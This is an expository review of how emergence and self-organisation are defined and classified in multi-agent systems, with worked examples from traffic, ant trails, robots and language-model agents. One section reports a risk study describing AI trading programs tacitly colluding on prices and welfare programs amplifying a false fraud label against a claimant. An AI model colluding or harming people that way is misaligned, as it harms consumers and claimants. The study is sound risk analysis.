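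*EB-DEVS* (Foguelman, Henning and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build this kind of feedback into a simulation. Components send selected information upwards, a function combines it into a macro-level state, and each component can read that state when it updates its own. The macro-level state changes only when messages arrive from the components, so the whole cannot act independently of its parts. However, the modeller has to choose in advance which macro-level quantity the components can read. Foguelman and colleagues warn that explicitly encoding an emergent property would leave no true emergence and no surprise.

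In *See Emergence as a Metaknowledge*, David and Courdier propose, but do not test, a framework in which a simulation can turn a group it detects into a new agent. For example, if a hundred fish stayed close together for long enough and exchanged information about where to go, the simulation could create a shoal agent. The shoal would choose the direction for all of them, so the computer would not have to simulate their exchanges. It would really steer the fish, but only because the programmers had made it another part of the system.

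Müller's definition is hardest to apply when nobody knows what the agents have noticed. A driver who hears a traffic report is an easy case. Ashery and colleagues' language-model agents saw only their own last five interactions, which was too little to meet the first condition, so their convention was probably weak in Müller's sense. If each agent also received a count of the letters in use and acted on it, the convention would become strong. The convention would be harder to classify if an agent guessed from five matches on F that everyone used it, because a researcher would have to show that the agent had made this guess and that the guess had affected its choice.

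### More than the agents produce separately

In 2003, Aleš Kubík defined emergence by comparing two sets of observable states. His definition makes precise the common idea that emergence means the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Taken literally, that idea is puzzling because, as Deguet and colleagues point out, a system is composed of its parts and cannot be more than them.

Kubík represents each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols on a grid that all the agents share. A "word" is a complete state of the system, and a "language" is the set of words that the rules can produce from a given start. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, write the definition as:

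L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

L_whole contains every state the system reaches when the agents interact. To obtain L_sum, one runs each agent alone in the environment, records the states it passes through, and superimposes the results in every combination. The minus sign means that L_ξ contains only the states in L_whole that are not in L_sum.

Suppose a ring road has five cells, with a broken-down car in cell 4. A second car starts in cell 1 and moves one cell per step unless the next cell is occupied. Alone, it would circle forever through all five cells at speed 1. Behind the broken-down car, it reaches cell 3 and stops. L_whole therefore has four states, with the second car in cell 1, 2 or 3 at speed 1, or in cell 3 at speed 0. L_sum contains all of these except the last, because the second car never stops when it is alone. L_ξ has one member, the state with the second car stopped in cell 3.

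This example also shows two limitations. First, the result depends on which attributes the modeller includes, since L_ξ would be empty if the states recorded positions but not speeds. Second, a car waiting behind an obstacle is hardly what people mean by emergence, and it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because anyone can predict it without a simulation. Szabo and Teo partly allow for this by treating L_ξ as a set of candidates, whereas Kubík counted every state in it as emergent. An expert then applies a further criterion to pick out a property such as flocking. The method can therefore find candidate states without anyone knowing the pattern in advance, but it does not identify which of them matter.

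Kubík's example was the Game of Life, in which the agents are cells that never move. Szabo and Teo extended the approach to agents that move, differ in type, and enter or leave the system. They tested it on simulated ducks and geese that avoid all nearby birds but match speed and group only with their own type. In one run with five of each on an 8 by 8 grid, the system returned at step 12 to its state at step 4, so L_whole had 12 states. All but the starting state were in L_ξ. Ten of those 11 counted as flocking, meaning that at least five birds of one type flew together, each next to another of its type.

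The sets differed enormously in size when Szabo and Teo varied the number of birds:

| Birds | States in L_whole | States in L_sum | States in L_ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

Almost all the computation goes into L_sum. In the worst case, n moving agents with s possible states each, on a grid of x by y cells, give (xy)ⁿsⁿ combinations. For ten birds on 64 cells, the positions alone could give more than 10¹⁸. The actual total was much smaller because a lone bird flies in a straight line, but the calculation still took about an hour. Much of that computation is wasted, since, as Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014) note in *Understanding Complex Systems*, the combinations often include illegal states. On the ring road, for instance, L_sum includes a state with the moving car in cell 5, beyond a breakdown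 that it could never pass.

Szabo and Teo therefore devised a shortcut that avoids L_sum. They measure how much the agents have changed since the start, subtract the change each would have made alone, and treat a state as emergent if the remainder exceeds a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.1, this method processed 1,024 birds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in about nine hours. But it classed 4,060 of the 4,072 states as emergent, so the expert still has to sort nearly all of them. The threshold can also decide the result. In a test with 64 birds on a smaller grid, a threshold of 0.2 would have admitted 217 of 220 states, and a threshold of 0.4 only three. Szabo and Teo add that the shortcut covers only direct interaction between agents, which excludes ants that influence one another through pheromone on the ground.

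### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to the five test cases, the four definitions give different verdicts:

| Case | Surprise | Shorter description | Müller | Whole minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure | Not eligible | No | Weak at most | No, for an ideal gas |
| Magnet | Not eligible | Yes | Weak at most | No |
| Ant trail | Only in a simulation that surprises | Yes | Weak | Yes, if the trail is stronger than one ant could keep up |
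| Traffic jam | Only in a simulation that surprises | Yes | Weak, or strong if drivers act on traffic reports | Yes, if states include speed |
| Language-model convention | Depends on the observer | Yes | Weak, or strong if agents learn and use the majority's choice | No, if states include only letters |

Gas pressure has the weakest claim to being emergent. A pressure reading gives almost no information about any single molecule, so it does not shorten a list of what the molecules are doing. In an ideal gas, the molecules do not affect one another, so every state of the whole is a combination of states they could reach separately. Müller's definition leaves some doubt, because it is unclear when one language can be composed from another. Pressure is the total of many small pushes, which suggests that the language of pressure can be composed from the language of molecules, but a traffic jam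 can similarly be described as a number of slow cars close together.

The definitions differ more clearly on the magnet and the convention. Once the atoms in a region line up, a single direction can replace a long list of individual directions, so the description becomes much shorter. But an atom without neighbours can point either way, so L_sum already includes the state in which all the atoms point up. Similarly, language-model agents with no history showed no preference between two letters, so agents choosing separately could all pick the same letter by chance. These states are possible without interaction. Interaction makes them likely, but a comparison of sets ignores how likely a state is. Szabo and Teo's birds avoid the problem because a lone bird never changes its velocity. For agents that choose partly at random, one would have to compare how often states occur, as information-theoretic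 measures of emergence do.

The surprise test has a different problem with language-model agents. It requires an observer who fully knows the design, but researchers write the instructions and decide how agents meet without writing the model's responses. If L1 contains only the instructions, the convention may surprise an observer just because they do not know how one agent behaves. If L1 also includes how agents respond to a match or a mismatch, the agreement is much less surprising.

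## What types of emergence occur in multi-agent systems?

Someone building a group of agents may want to know what kind of emergence to expect. Jochen Fromm proposed a classification for this purpose in *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), and researchers still use it. He doubts that formal definitions such as Kubík's can capture emergence, because emergence creates new entities with their own laws. He therefore accepts the minimal definition and sorts the many cases it covers by their feedback.

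### Four types and their feedback

Type I emergence has no top-down feedback (the whole does not influence its parts). Type Ia systems, such as clocks and ordinary software, do what someone planned. Each part of a clock has a fixed role, and a designer has adjusted the parts so that together they tell the time. These systems are brittle because one defective part can stop everything.

Type Ib is unintended and covers statistical properties of many similar parts, such as the pressure of a gas or the slope of a sandpile, but only if the property makes no sense for a single part. The average salary of a group of computer scientists does not qualify, because each of them has a salary. Fromm also includes chain reactions such as avalanches, in which each part sets off the next. He concedes that Type Ib "can barely be called emergence".

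In Type II, a pattern that the agents produce influences them in turn. The influence can be direct, as when a bird stays near its flock, or can pass through the environment, as when an ant follows pheromone. Negative feedback counteracts a change and produces the stable Type IIa. For example, a high price reduces demand, which brings the price back down. Positive feedback amplifies a change and produces the unstable Type IIb, such as a bubble in share prices. Fromm also includes lock-in in Type IIb, as when people bought VHS recorders because other people had them, until VHS had captured the whole market.

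Type III combines several feedback loops. In Type IIIa, positive feedback dominates at short range and negative feedback at long range. This is one explanation of a leopard's spots. A chemical activator promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor, which spreads faster. The activator dominates near its source, where a spot forms, and the inhibitor prevents spots from forming further out. Fromm sees a similar pattern over time in stock markets, where rising prices first attract imitators and later deter buyers. In Type IIIb, which he calls adaptive, a barrier holds a system back until something helps the system cross it. A mass extinction, for instance, can allow new kinds of species to evolve.

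Type IV, Fromm's version of strong emergence, is the appearance of an entirely new evolutionary system with its own code. His two main examples are life, which uses the genetic code, and culture, which uses language.

| Type | Feedback | Roles of the parts | Predictability | Fromm's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, intended | None | Fixed | Predictable | Clocks, steam engines, software |
| Ib, unintended | Only between peers | Fixed | Predictable | Gas pressure, slope of a sandpile, avalanches |
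| IIa, stable | Top-down, negative | Flexible | In principle, but not in every detail | Ant foraging, flocks, market prices |
| IIb, unstable | Top-down, positive | Flexible | In principle, but not in every detail | Bubbles, fads, lock-in |
| IIIa, mixed | Positive at short range, negative at long range | Fluctuating | Not predictable, or chaotic | Animal coats, stock markets, gliders |
| IIIb, adaptive | Many loops | Old roles vanish and new ones appear | Not predictable, or chaotic | Evolution after mass extinctions, scientific revolutions |
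| IV, strong | All of the above, and between systems | A new world of roles | Not predictable even in principle | Life, culture |

### One fleet of robots, seven kinds of behaviour

An imaginary fleet of warehouse robots shows how the types differ. At first, a central program gives each robot a fixed route, and the fleet fills orders as planned (type Ia). Then one robot stops for a dropped box. The robots behind it brake one after another, and a wave of braking passes down the aisle (type Ib).

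Suppose the robots can instead choose their own routes and see how crowded each aisle is. If they avoid crowded aisles, the traffic spreads out and stays spread out (IIa). If they treat a crowded aisle as a sign of a good route, more robots join it and most of the fleet ends up in one place (IIb). If they follow nearby robots but avoid aisles that have been full for several minutes, convoys form, break up and form again elsewhere (IIIa).

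Next, the main conveyor belt fails and the old division of labor no longer works. Robots that can learn might start handing loads to one another, creating a relay role that nobody designed (IIIb). For Type IV, the fleet would need something like a culture, with a code for storing and copying ways of working, and variations that spread or die out over many generations of robots.

The same robots can show several types of emergence, so the types evidently classify behaviours rather than systems. The example also shows why the scheme appeals to engineers, since reversing a single response, from avoiding crowds to joining them, made the robots cluster instead of spreading out evenly.

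### Other ways to sort emergence

Fromm drew partly on criteria that the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen proposed in a 1991 paper. Heylighen's summary of the paper in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen* defines emergence as a process that no fixed model can describe. Fromm lists the criteria as the variety of states open to the new system, the amount of outside influence while it forms, the kind of constraint that maintains its identity (absolute or contingent), and the number of levels involved. A system can score high on one criterion and low on another, but Fromm objects that they are not fully independent, since a process with many levels will also produce more variety.

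A different scheme depends on what an observer would have to know. Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, distinguishes four types:

- **Type 0** compares the whole with its parts in isolation. A list of the atoms in an object leaves out how they are arranged, and so leaves out most of the object's properties.
- **Type 1**, or weak emergence, compares the whole with its parts, their positions and their interactions. The information is all there, but the large-scale behaviour is hard to extract from it.
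- **Type 2** concerns constraints on the whole set of states that a system can be in.
- **Type 3** concerns the relation between a system and its environment. Nobody can tell from a key alone which door it opens.

Bar-Yam counts both Types 2 and 3 as strong emergence. A small example of Type 2 is a set of three switches of which an odd number must always be on, so the allowed states are 100, 010, 001 and 111. Any two settings determine the third, but this rule can't be found by watching only two switches, because they take every combination of on and off. The rule is a real property of the whole, but it is not strong emergence in the philosophers' sense, because anyone with the list of allowed states can deduce it. *Emergence in Dynamical Systems* (2013) similarly complains that the New England Complex Systems Institute, where Bar-Yam works, studies weak emergence while often giving the impression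 of something more.

Bar-Yam does not use feedback to distinguish types of emergence. Type 1 groups pressure, magnetism and traffic jams together as collective behaviours, though Bar-Yam warns that some behaviours on the list may turn out to need strong emergence. *How emergence arises* (de Haan, 2006) goes further and avoids any reference to the underlying mechanism, so that researchers can compare emergence in ecosystems, societies and other systems on equal terms. Its typology pays particular attention to where the observer stands relative to the system, which also matters in Müller's definitions. These schemes offer less practical guidance because they are so general. For example, an engineer whose robots keep piling up in one aisle learns more from looking for positive feedback than from classifying the pile-up as Type 1.

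### Do the types stay apart?

All five test cases count as emergent under Fromm's classification because Type I includes any property that only the whole can have. Their specific types are harder to determine. Fromm places gas pressure in Type Ib and ant foraging in Type IIa, but the magnet, the traffic jam and the language-model convention have to be classified using his definitions.

Fromm first says that Type I has "no feedback at all", but later lists feedback between peers as a feature of Type Ib. His heading for the type, "without top-down feedback", avoids this contradiction. He compares peer feedback to a domino effect, which is not feedback in the usual sense because nothing returns to the first domino.

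The influence of peers is harder to distinguish from the influence of the whole. On the Nagoya circle, each driver reacted to the car in front, which suggests Type Ib. But the same braking could also be classed as Type IIb, top-down positive feedback, because the jam made arriving cars brake and so kept itself going. Fromm suggests a test for agents that interact directly. Top-down feedback requires them to distinguish between scales, like birds that keep their distance from one neighbour but stay close to the group. By this test, an ordinary jam is Type Ib and becomes Type II when drivers act on traffic reports, which is close to Müller's distinction between weak and strong emergence. The magnet is also Type Ib, since each atom responds only to its neighbours.

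The ant trail is harder to classify because it could fit three of the subtypes. Fromm puts it in the stable Type IIa, where feedback is usually negative. But a trail grows by positive feedback until evaporation and the limited number of ants stop the growth, and this combination of positive and negative feedback resembles Type IIIa. When a colony settles on one of two equal branches, small early differences decide the outcome, as they did with VHS, a Type IIb example.

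The sign of the feedback does not determine whether the result is stable. Positive feedback makes an undecided state unstable, but it can make the eventual outcome very stable. Fromm describes the victory of a product like VHS as a "frozen lock-in state", even though he lists it under unstable emergence. The language-model convention also combines the positive feedback of Type IIb with the stability of Type IIa. An even split between letters does not last, but once every agent uses the same letter, little can dislodge it.

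Gliders in the Game of Life do not fit their class either. Fromm puts them in Type IIIa because they move by repeatedly expanding and contracting, which he attributes to coupled positive and negative feedback. But Type III is supposed to be unpredictable or chaotic, and a glider on an empty grid can be predicted with a simple shortcut. Type III is also supposed to contain open systems, but Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* gives cellular automata as typical examples of closed ones. Leopards' coats are a milder mismatch. A biologist can be confident that there will be spots but cannot say where each one will be, which matches the description of Type II as predictable in principle but not in every detail.

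### The argument from 10¹²⁰

To support the claim that Type IV emergence is unpredictable in principle, Fromm cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe, if it were a computer, could have processed about 10¹²⁰ bits of information in its 14 billion years. Fromm follows another physicist, Paul Davies, in treating this number as a limit on what low-level laws can determine. On this argument, if a system has more possible arrangements than that, no rule about its smallest parts could control its behaviour at higher levels. Fromm's first example is proteins. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of n amino acids has 20ⁿ possible sequences, and he takes n to be between 60 and 100.

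Only part of Fromm's range of 60 to 100 amino acids exceeds the limit of 10¹²⁰. A protein of 60 amino acids has 20⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁷⁸, while one of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰. Proteins exceed the limit once they reach 93 amino acids. Fromm's other example, an English sentence of seven words with seven letters each, also falls short, with 26⁴⁹ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁹. These shortfalls hardly matter, because many proteins and most texts are long enough to exceed the limit.

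Under the 10¹²⁰ limit, far too many systems would count as Type IV. If we record only whether each molecule in a box of gas is in the left or right half, 399 molecules already have more than 10¹²⁰ possible arrangements, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. By this argument, gas pressure should be Type IV, but Fromm puts it in Type Ib, and a short formula predicts it. Likewise, 120 language-model agents choosing from ten letters have 10¹²⁰ possible combinations of choices, but their agreement on a letter is not comparable to the origin of life.

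Predicting a system rarely requires examining all its possible arrangements, however many there are. The R pentomino ends up in an area of 51 by 109 cells, which could hold about 10¹⁶⁷³ different patterns, but a computer running it only has to calculate one sequence of 1,103 steps. A physical limit on computing also would not make anything strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense, which does not depend on how long a derivation takes.

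Fromm's better argument, which does not need the number, is that a system that arises through Type IV emergence could run on different parts. His example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, built out of patterns in the Game of Life. What it computes does not depend on Conway's rule, and the same machine could be made of something else. This is a real form of independence from the micro-level, and language has it too, since a sentence can be spoken, printed or stored on a disk. But anyone could still deduce each step of that Turing machine from Conway's rule. This independence therefore does not meet Fromm's own definition of Type IV, which says that nobody could reduce the new properties to the parts and their laws "even in principle".

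Type IV makes more sense as a name for the appearance of a new code. Even then, it needs a clearer boundary, because *Ten Questions about Emergence* counts a pheromone gradient as a code, and the ant trail is supposed to be Type IIa. Fromm could answer that DNA and language combine a few symbols into an endless range of messages, which a pheromone gradient cannot do.

### Do feedback, roles and predictability agree?

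Sorting systems by feedback, by roles and by predictability does not always give the same classes, although Fromm maintains that it does. Gliders combine several kinds of feedback but are perfectly predictable. An avalanche has no top-down feedback, but its size is hard to predict. The drivers on the Nagoya circle kept the same role throughout, as in Type I, but at some densities nobody could have predicted whether they would jam. Negative feedback can even make a system easier to predict, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

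Fromm could reply that he set out to classify emergence only roughly, and that he calls the result a first step. He could also argue that the three features tend to increase together in nature. In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, he says that the influence of evolution grows from Type I to Type IV. If evolution tends to add feedback loops, create new roles and make behaviour harder to predict, the three would increase together because they share a cause.

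That is plausible for living things, but it offers little help with designed agents, which can have any combination of the features. An engineer can give warehouse robots both permanently fixed roles and several feedback loops, so it is safer to describe their feedback, roles and predictability separately than to infer one from another.

### The types in a study of AI risks

Fromm's scheme is still in use. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call it a standard taxonomy and use it to look for ways in which interacting AI systems could harm a large part of society. Their study is exploratory and contains no experiments. They devised a graphical notation, Agentology, with one kind of diagram that shows who interacts with whom and another that shows the order of events and the feedback between them. They identified 17 risks by diagramming examples of Fromm's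 types, surveying published research, and writing two scenarios about the near future.

They set aside Type I because they think it arises only from deterministic or passive components, and Type IV because they know of no multi-agent system that produces it. Most of the risks they classify by type fall under Type IIb or III.

Two of the Type IIb risks come from a scenario about an electricity market. The first is herding. A favourable forecast prompts several trading programs to buy, which raises the price slightly. Programs that follow trends then buy as well, the trade press reports the rise, and the reports set off more buying. The second is tacit collusion. One company's program raises its price a little, a competitor's program learns that it can do the same without losing customers, and both keep the higher price although nobody agreed to anything. Darius and colleagues cite some evidence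 for collusion from outside the scenario, a simulation of competing car-charging companies that found moderate collusion of this kind.

Type III risks involve more feedback loops. If the market also contains programs that bet against trends and others that fake them, prices may swing chaotically. In the second scenario, welfare offices use programs that share information about claimants. One program wrongly labels a person as high-risk, and the others treat the label as fact. Extra checks then uncover more irregularities, which seem to confirm the label. The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, but Darius and colleagues know of no welfare office that yet uses multi-agent systems.

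Fromm's types contribute less to this analysis than their prominence suggests. Darius and colleagues first use them to rule out some kinds of emergence, and they may rule out too much. They say that Type Ib will not occur among intelligent agents, but Type Ib includes chain reactions, and in their own electricity scenario a blackout spreads as the failure of one part of the grid overloads others. They classify this as Type IIIb, on the grounds that the system shifts into an entirely new and harmful state.

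They also change the definitions so that stable Type IIa needs both positive and negative feedback, and Type IIb results from only one of the two. These definitions suit the ant trail better than Fromm's wording does, but taken literally they classify a thermostat as unstable, because it has only negative feedback.

Elsewhere, the labels come after the explanation and add little to it. Darius and colleagues call herding and collusion unstable because their feedback is positive, but they also describe collusion as settling into an equilibrium. In their final list, herding appears among risks that lead a system onto a course that is "by itself stable". They tentatively suggest that the conventions of language-model populations might be Type IIIb, but admit that the barrier and triggering event this type requires are not yet clear. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments there was no obvious barrier,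 and positive feedback between matching agents is enough to explain the agreement.

The final list groups the risks under headings such as communication, coalitions, shared resources and the stage of a system's life at which they arise, instead of using Fromm's types. Collusion, which was Type IIb, shares a heading with echo chambers, which were Type IIIa. The list mentions the types only to remark that several Type II problems can combine into a Type III problem.

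The types are based on which feedback loops amplify a change and which dampen it, and that question is more useful than the type labels. Darius and colleagues apply it to language models that learn from web text, some of it written by other models. The quality of the text can hold up as long as people correct the false statements. If programs collect the text unchecked, each generation of models can learn the errors of the last and add its own. Comparing the two cases identifies human correction as the loop to protect, and the comparison doesn't require the labels IIa and IIb.

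## How does emergence differ from self-organisation?

Positive feedback among agents often produces a pattern that no single agent has and makes the group more orderly. Emergence concerns how the pattern relates to the agents, while self-organisation is a process in which a system gains and keeps structure without external control. In *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) complain that much of the literature treats the two words as synonyms because the phenomena often occur together. They argue that either can occur without the other.

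### Ashby and Prigogine

The term "self-organisation" seems to have first appeared in a 1947 paper by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied control and feedback in machines and living things. For Ashby, a system's organisation is the rule that determines its next state from its present state and any outside input, and a self-organising system is one that changes its own rule.

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no machine can organise itself alone. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to avoid crowded aisles. Its learning procedure has changed its rule for choosing aisles, but the procedure itself has stayed the same. The whole robot, including its learning procedure, can therefore be described by a single rule that never changed. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine can appear to organise itself only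 when it is coupled to another machine, as the robot's steering is to its learning. Ashby had built such a machine, the homeostat, which could recover its balance after a disturbance. Goldstein, in an introduction to *Principles of the self-organizing system*, attributes this ability to an upper level that reorganised the lower one at random.

Most later writers use "organisation" differently, to mean a pattern or arrangement. The trail of a foraging ant colony is a new arrangement, but the colony does not organise itself in Ashby's sense, because the ants follow pheromone by the same rule before and after the trail forms.

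The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his 1977 award gives the example of a layer of liquid heated from below. Once the heating passes a certain point, the liquid starts to circulate, and this movement carries most of the heat. Prigogine called patterns like this circulation dissipative structures because, as the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* explains, the exchange of energy with the surroundings both forms and maintains them. Prigogine's *Order Through Fluctuation* (1976) describes how chance fluctuations can push such a system into a state with a different structure.

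An ant trail needs constant upkeep, and so does a traffic jam, which disappears if no more cars arrive. Iron below its Curie temperature, however, keeps its magnetic order without any supply of energy, so it counts as self-organising only if the definition does not require an energy supply.

### Two working definitions

De Wolf and Holvoet define emergence as the appearance of coherent macro-level behaviour, structure or properties that arise over time from interactions between the parts and are new relative to those parts. In self-organisation, systems "acquire and maintain structure themselves, without external control", and adapt as conditions change. They support each definition with characteristics that they collected from earlier work:

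| | Emergence | Self-organisation |
|---|---|---|
| What must appear | Coherent macro-level behaviour that is new relative to the parts | More order than before |
| What must be absent | A part that directs the whole or represents its behaviour | Control from outside the system |
| What it withstands | Failure or replacement of single parts | Changes in the surroundings |
| Role of time | The behaviour arises as the parts interact | Order increases, and the system stays far from equilibrium |
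| Influence of the whole on its parts | Required | Not required |

"New" here means that no part has an explicit representation of the whole's behaviour, although that behaviour is implicit in what the parts do when they are together. This is closer to weak emergence than to Broad's idea of properties that nobody could deduce.

De Wolf and Holvoet give ant trails and traffic jams as examples of emergence. The trail and the jam persist while individual ants and cars come and go. The jam is a less convincing example of self-organisation, because De Wolf and Holvoet describe organisation as an arrangement that promotes a specific function, and a jam has no obvious function.

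Ashery and colleagues' language-model agents reached a convention that fits both definitions fairly well. The agents' choices became more orderly, nobody told them which letter to use, and none of them could see the whole population. The populations that agreed from their first interaction, however, gained no order, so they did not self-organise.

### Do the separating cases work?

De Wolf and Holvoet's main example of emergence without self-organisation is a gas in a steady state. They treat its volume as an emergent result of attraction and repulsion between the particles. The particles change places, but the amount of structure stays the same, so the gas is not organising itself.

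This example does not fit their own list of characteristics. Nothing new arises over time in a steady state, and the volume of a gas does not guide its molecules as a trail guides ants. A rigid container also fixes the volume, whatever forces act between the molecules. Their better example is a system that behaves chaotically because of interactions between its parts. This behaviour is emergent even though it never settles into anything that serves a function.

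A system can self-organise without emergence. Suppose warehouse robots elect one robot to plan every route, and elect another if it breaks down. The fleet self-organises because it gains and restores its structure without outside help. But the planner holds an explicit plan of what the fleet will do. For De Wolf and Holvoet, behaviour that one part already represents is not new, so it is not emergent. They also rule out emergence when every agent has a model of the global behaviour, or when the system cannot work if any one member is missing.

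These verdicts largely follow from the definition. If emergence requires decentralised control, no elected planner can produce it. De Wolf and Holvoet justify the requirement by saying that central control needs a representation of the global behaviour. However, a plan rarely covers everything a group does. The planner might choose every route without foreseeing that the robots will queue at one door. That queue could be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even though the fleet has a controller. The example therefore shows that planned behaviour can be self-organised, but not that centrally controlled groups lack emergence.

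De Wolf and Holvoet's condition on representations also conflicts with Müller's definition, under which a traffic jam is strongly emergent when drivers act on traffic reports. Each driver then has a representation of the jam, so the condition, taken literally, would mean that the jam is not emergent at all.

### Measuring an increase in order

The distinction also depends on what counts as order. Cosma Shalizi (2001) notes in *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata* that scientists recognise self-organisation when they see it, except when they disagree.

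Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, reject a fall in entropy as the sign of self-organisation, though physicists might naturally look for one. Entropy measures how many detailed states are open to a system. Models of magnets at low temperature have very low entropy but, in their view, no discernible organisation. Living things are highly organised without being in low-entropy states, and rising entropy drives some kinds of biological self-organisation.

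They measure organisation by how much an observer must know about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. For the best possible forecast, the observer needs to know only which group the actual past belongs to. If group *i* occurs with probability pᵢ, the statistical complexity is the average information needed to identify the group:

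C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A system has self-organised between two times if C has risen and outside influences do not account for the whole rise.

Suppose two robots share a charger that has two sockets but can charge only one robot at a time. At first, chance decides each minute which robot charges and which socket it uses. The past doesn't help predict what comes next, so C is 0. Later, the robots take turns, and each uses the same socket as the previous robot three times out of four. To predict what comes next, an observer now needs to remember which robot charged last (1 bit) and which socket it used (1 bit), so C is 2 bits. The robots self-organised if they worked this out between them, but they may not have if a dispatcher sent them a timetable.

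Suppose one robot breaks down and the other always charges at the left socket. The pattern is perfectly ordered, but C is again 0 because there is nothing to remember. Statistical complexity is zero for both complete disorder and complete uniformity, and positive in between.

Shalizi and colleagues tested the measure on simulated grids of 300 by 300 cells, each in one of four colours arranged in a cycle. A cell changes to the next colour if at least T of its eight neighbours already have it. From random starting colours, the grid develops incoherent local oscillations when T is 1, spiral waves when T is 2, turbulence when T is 3 and static blocks of colour when T is 4. Judging by eye, they expected the spirals to be the most organised, followed by the turbulence, and could not rank the other two. In 30 simulations for each value of T, measured complexity rose and then levelled off, with the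 spirals highest, then the turbulence, the blocks and the oscillations. The measure therefore matched their intuitive ranking where they had one. But nothing outside the simulations could have organised them, so the experiment did not test how to separate internal from external causes.

For the language-model convention, whether C rises between the start and the end depends on whether a researcher measures one run or pools many. The agents' first choices are close to random, and at the end they all use one letter every time. Measured from the letters within a single run, C is about zero at both points, although it may rise in between. If the researcher pools many runs that ended on different letters, an observer needs up to 3.3 bits to know which letter a population uses, so C has risen. A fully aligned magnet raises the same problem.

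### Emergence as more efficient prediction

Shalizi's thesis defines emergence with the same tools. The predictive efficiency of a description is the information that the past gives about the future, divided by the statistical complexity. It measures how much an observer can predict per bit remembered. A macro-level description is emergent if it has a higher predictive efficiency than the micro-level description it derives from.

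In the charger example, remembering whose turn it was removes all uncertainty about whose turn comes next, a gain of 1 bit. Remembering the socket gains only 0.19 bits, because a three-in-four chance still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The full description uses 2 bits of memory to get 1.19 bits of prediction, an efficiency of about 0.59. An observer who ignores the sockets and follows only the turns uses 1 bit of memory to get 1 bit of prediction, an efficiency of 1. This higher efficiency makes the turn-taking emergent in Shalizi's sense.

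A gas in a steady state also qualifies. Its temperature and pressure predict their future values very well, while tracking every molecule would take an enormous amount of information. This supports De Wolf and Holvoet's verdict better than their own list does. The magnet probably qualifies at ordinary temperatures, since heat constantly disturbs single atoms and following each disturbance adds little to a forecast. A jam probably does too, because its position and speed show roughly where it will be a minute later, and an ant trail may qualify for a similar reason. But once every language-model agent always uses the same letter, a list of their choices is as efficient as the word "unanimous", so the settled convention is not emergent by this test.

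Shalizi's definition does not require interaction between agents. A single robot that alternated between two tasks and chose its sockets in the same way would give identical figures. The definition is therefore suitable for choosing a description, but not for determining whether a group produced the pattern together.

### Does one cause the other?

De Wolf and Holvoet recommend combining emergence and self-organisation in large multi-agent systems. The individual agents are too simple to hold a plan for the whole system, so its behaviour has to emerge from their interactions. Such a system is also too complex for anyone to specify its structure in advance, so it has to organise itself. Ant trails are both emergent and self-organising, and because unused trails evaporate, the colony can abandon one when conditions change.

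Researchers disagree about how emergence and self-organisation are connected when they occur together. Some treat self-organisation as the cause, with the agents' interactions as the organising process and emergent properties as the result. Others treat it as an effect, arguing that the micro-level is often too disordered to count as organised, so order can increase only in the macro-level pattern.

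Parunak and Brueckner (2001), in *Entropy and Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the second view and support it with a simulation. A stationary agent releases pheromone molecules that move at random, and a walking agent tries to reach it by following them. Parunak and Brueckner measured the entropy of the molecules' positions (the micro-level) and of the agents' positions (the macro-level). The molecules' entropy rose as they spread out, while the walker's position became much more predictable than it would have been without guidance. Total entropy could therefore increase even as the agents became more orderly, which removes the apparent conflict with the second law of thermodynamics.

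The simulation shows that order among agents can depend on disorder elsewhere, since the walker could not find its target if the molecules never spread. But the molecules would spread just as much if no walker followed them, so the walker becoming more ordered does not cause the molecules to become more disordered. The entropy here measures uncertainty about simulated positions. It does not include the heat a real ant gives off, which would matter to a physicist applying the second law.

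De Wolf and Holvoet see further support for the second view in Shalizi's remark that "self-organisation increases [statistical] complexity, while emergence, generally speaking, reduces it". But the increase is a change in one system over time, while the reduction is a difference between two descriptions of that system at the same time. Complexity rose from 0 to 2 bits when the robots learned to take turns, then fell to 1 bit when the observer ignored the sockets. Neither change caused the other, although the observer could describe a pattern of turns only because the robots had developed one.

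### Where does the system end?

Whether a system organises itself depends on where one draws its boundary. De Wolf and Holvoet give the example of plugging a new device into a computer. The computer is self-organising if it configures the drivers itself, but not if the user has to install them. Yet the computer and the user together need no outside help in either case. Similarly, a fleet that follows a dispatcher's timetable becomes self-organising if the dispatcher counts as part of the fleet. De Wolf and Holvoet would still not call it emergent, because one of its parts would hold the plan.

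Under one definition, a self-organising system can receive data from outside, but not control instructions. That distinction is hard to apply to language-model agents, because they receive both reports of what others are doing and orders to copy them as text. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the scoring rewarded agents for matching each other but did not favour any letter, so it pushed the populations towards agreement but not towards a particular convention.

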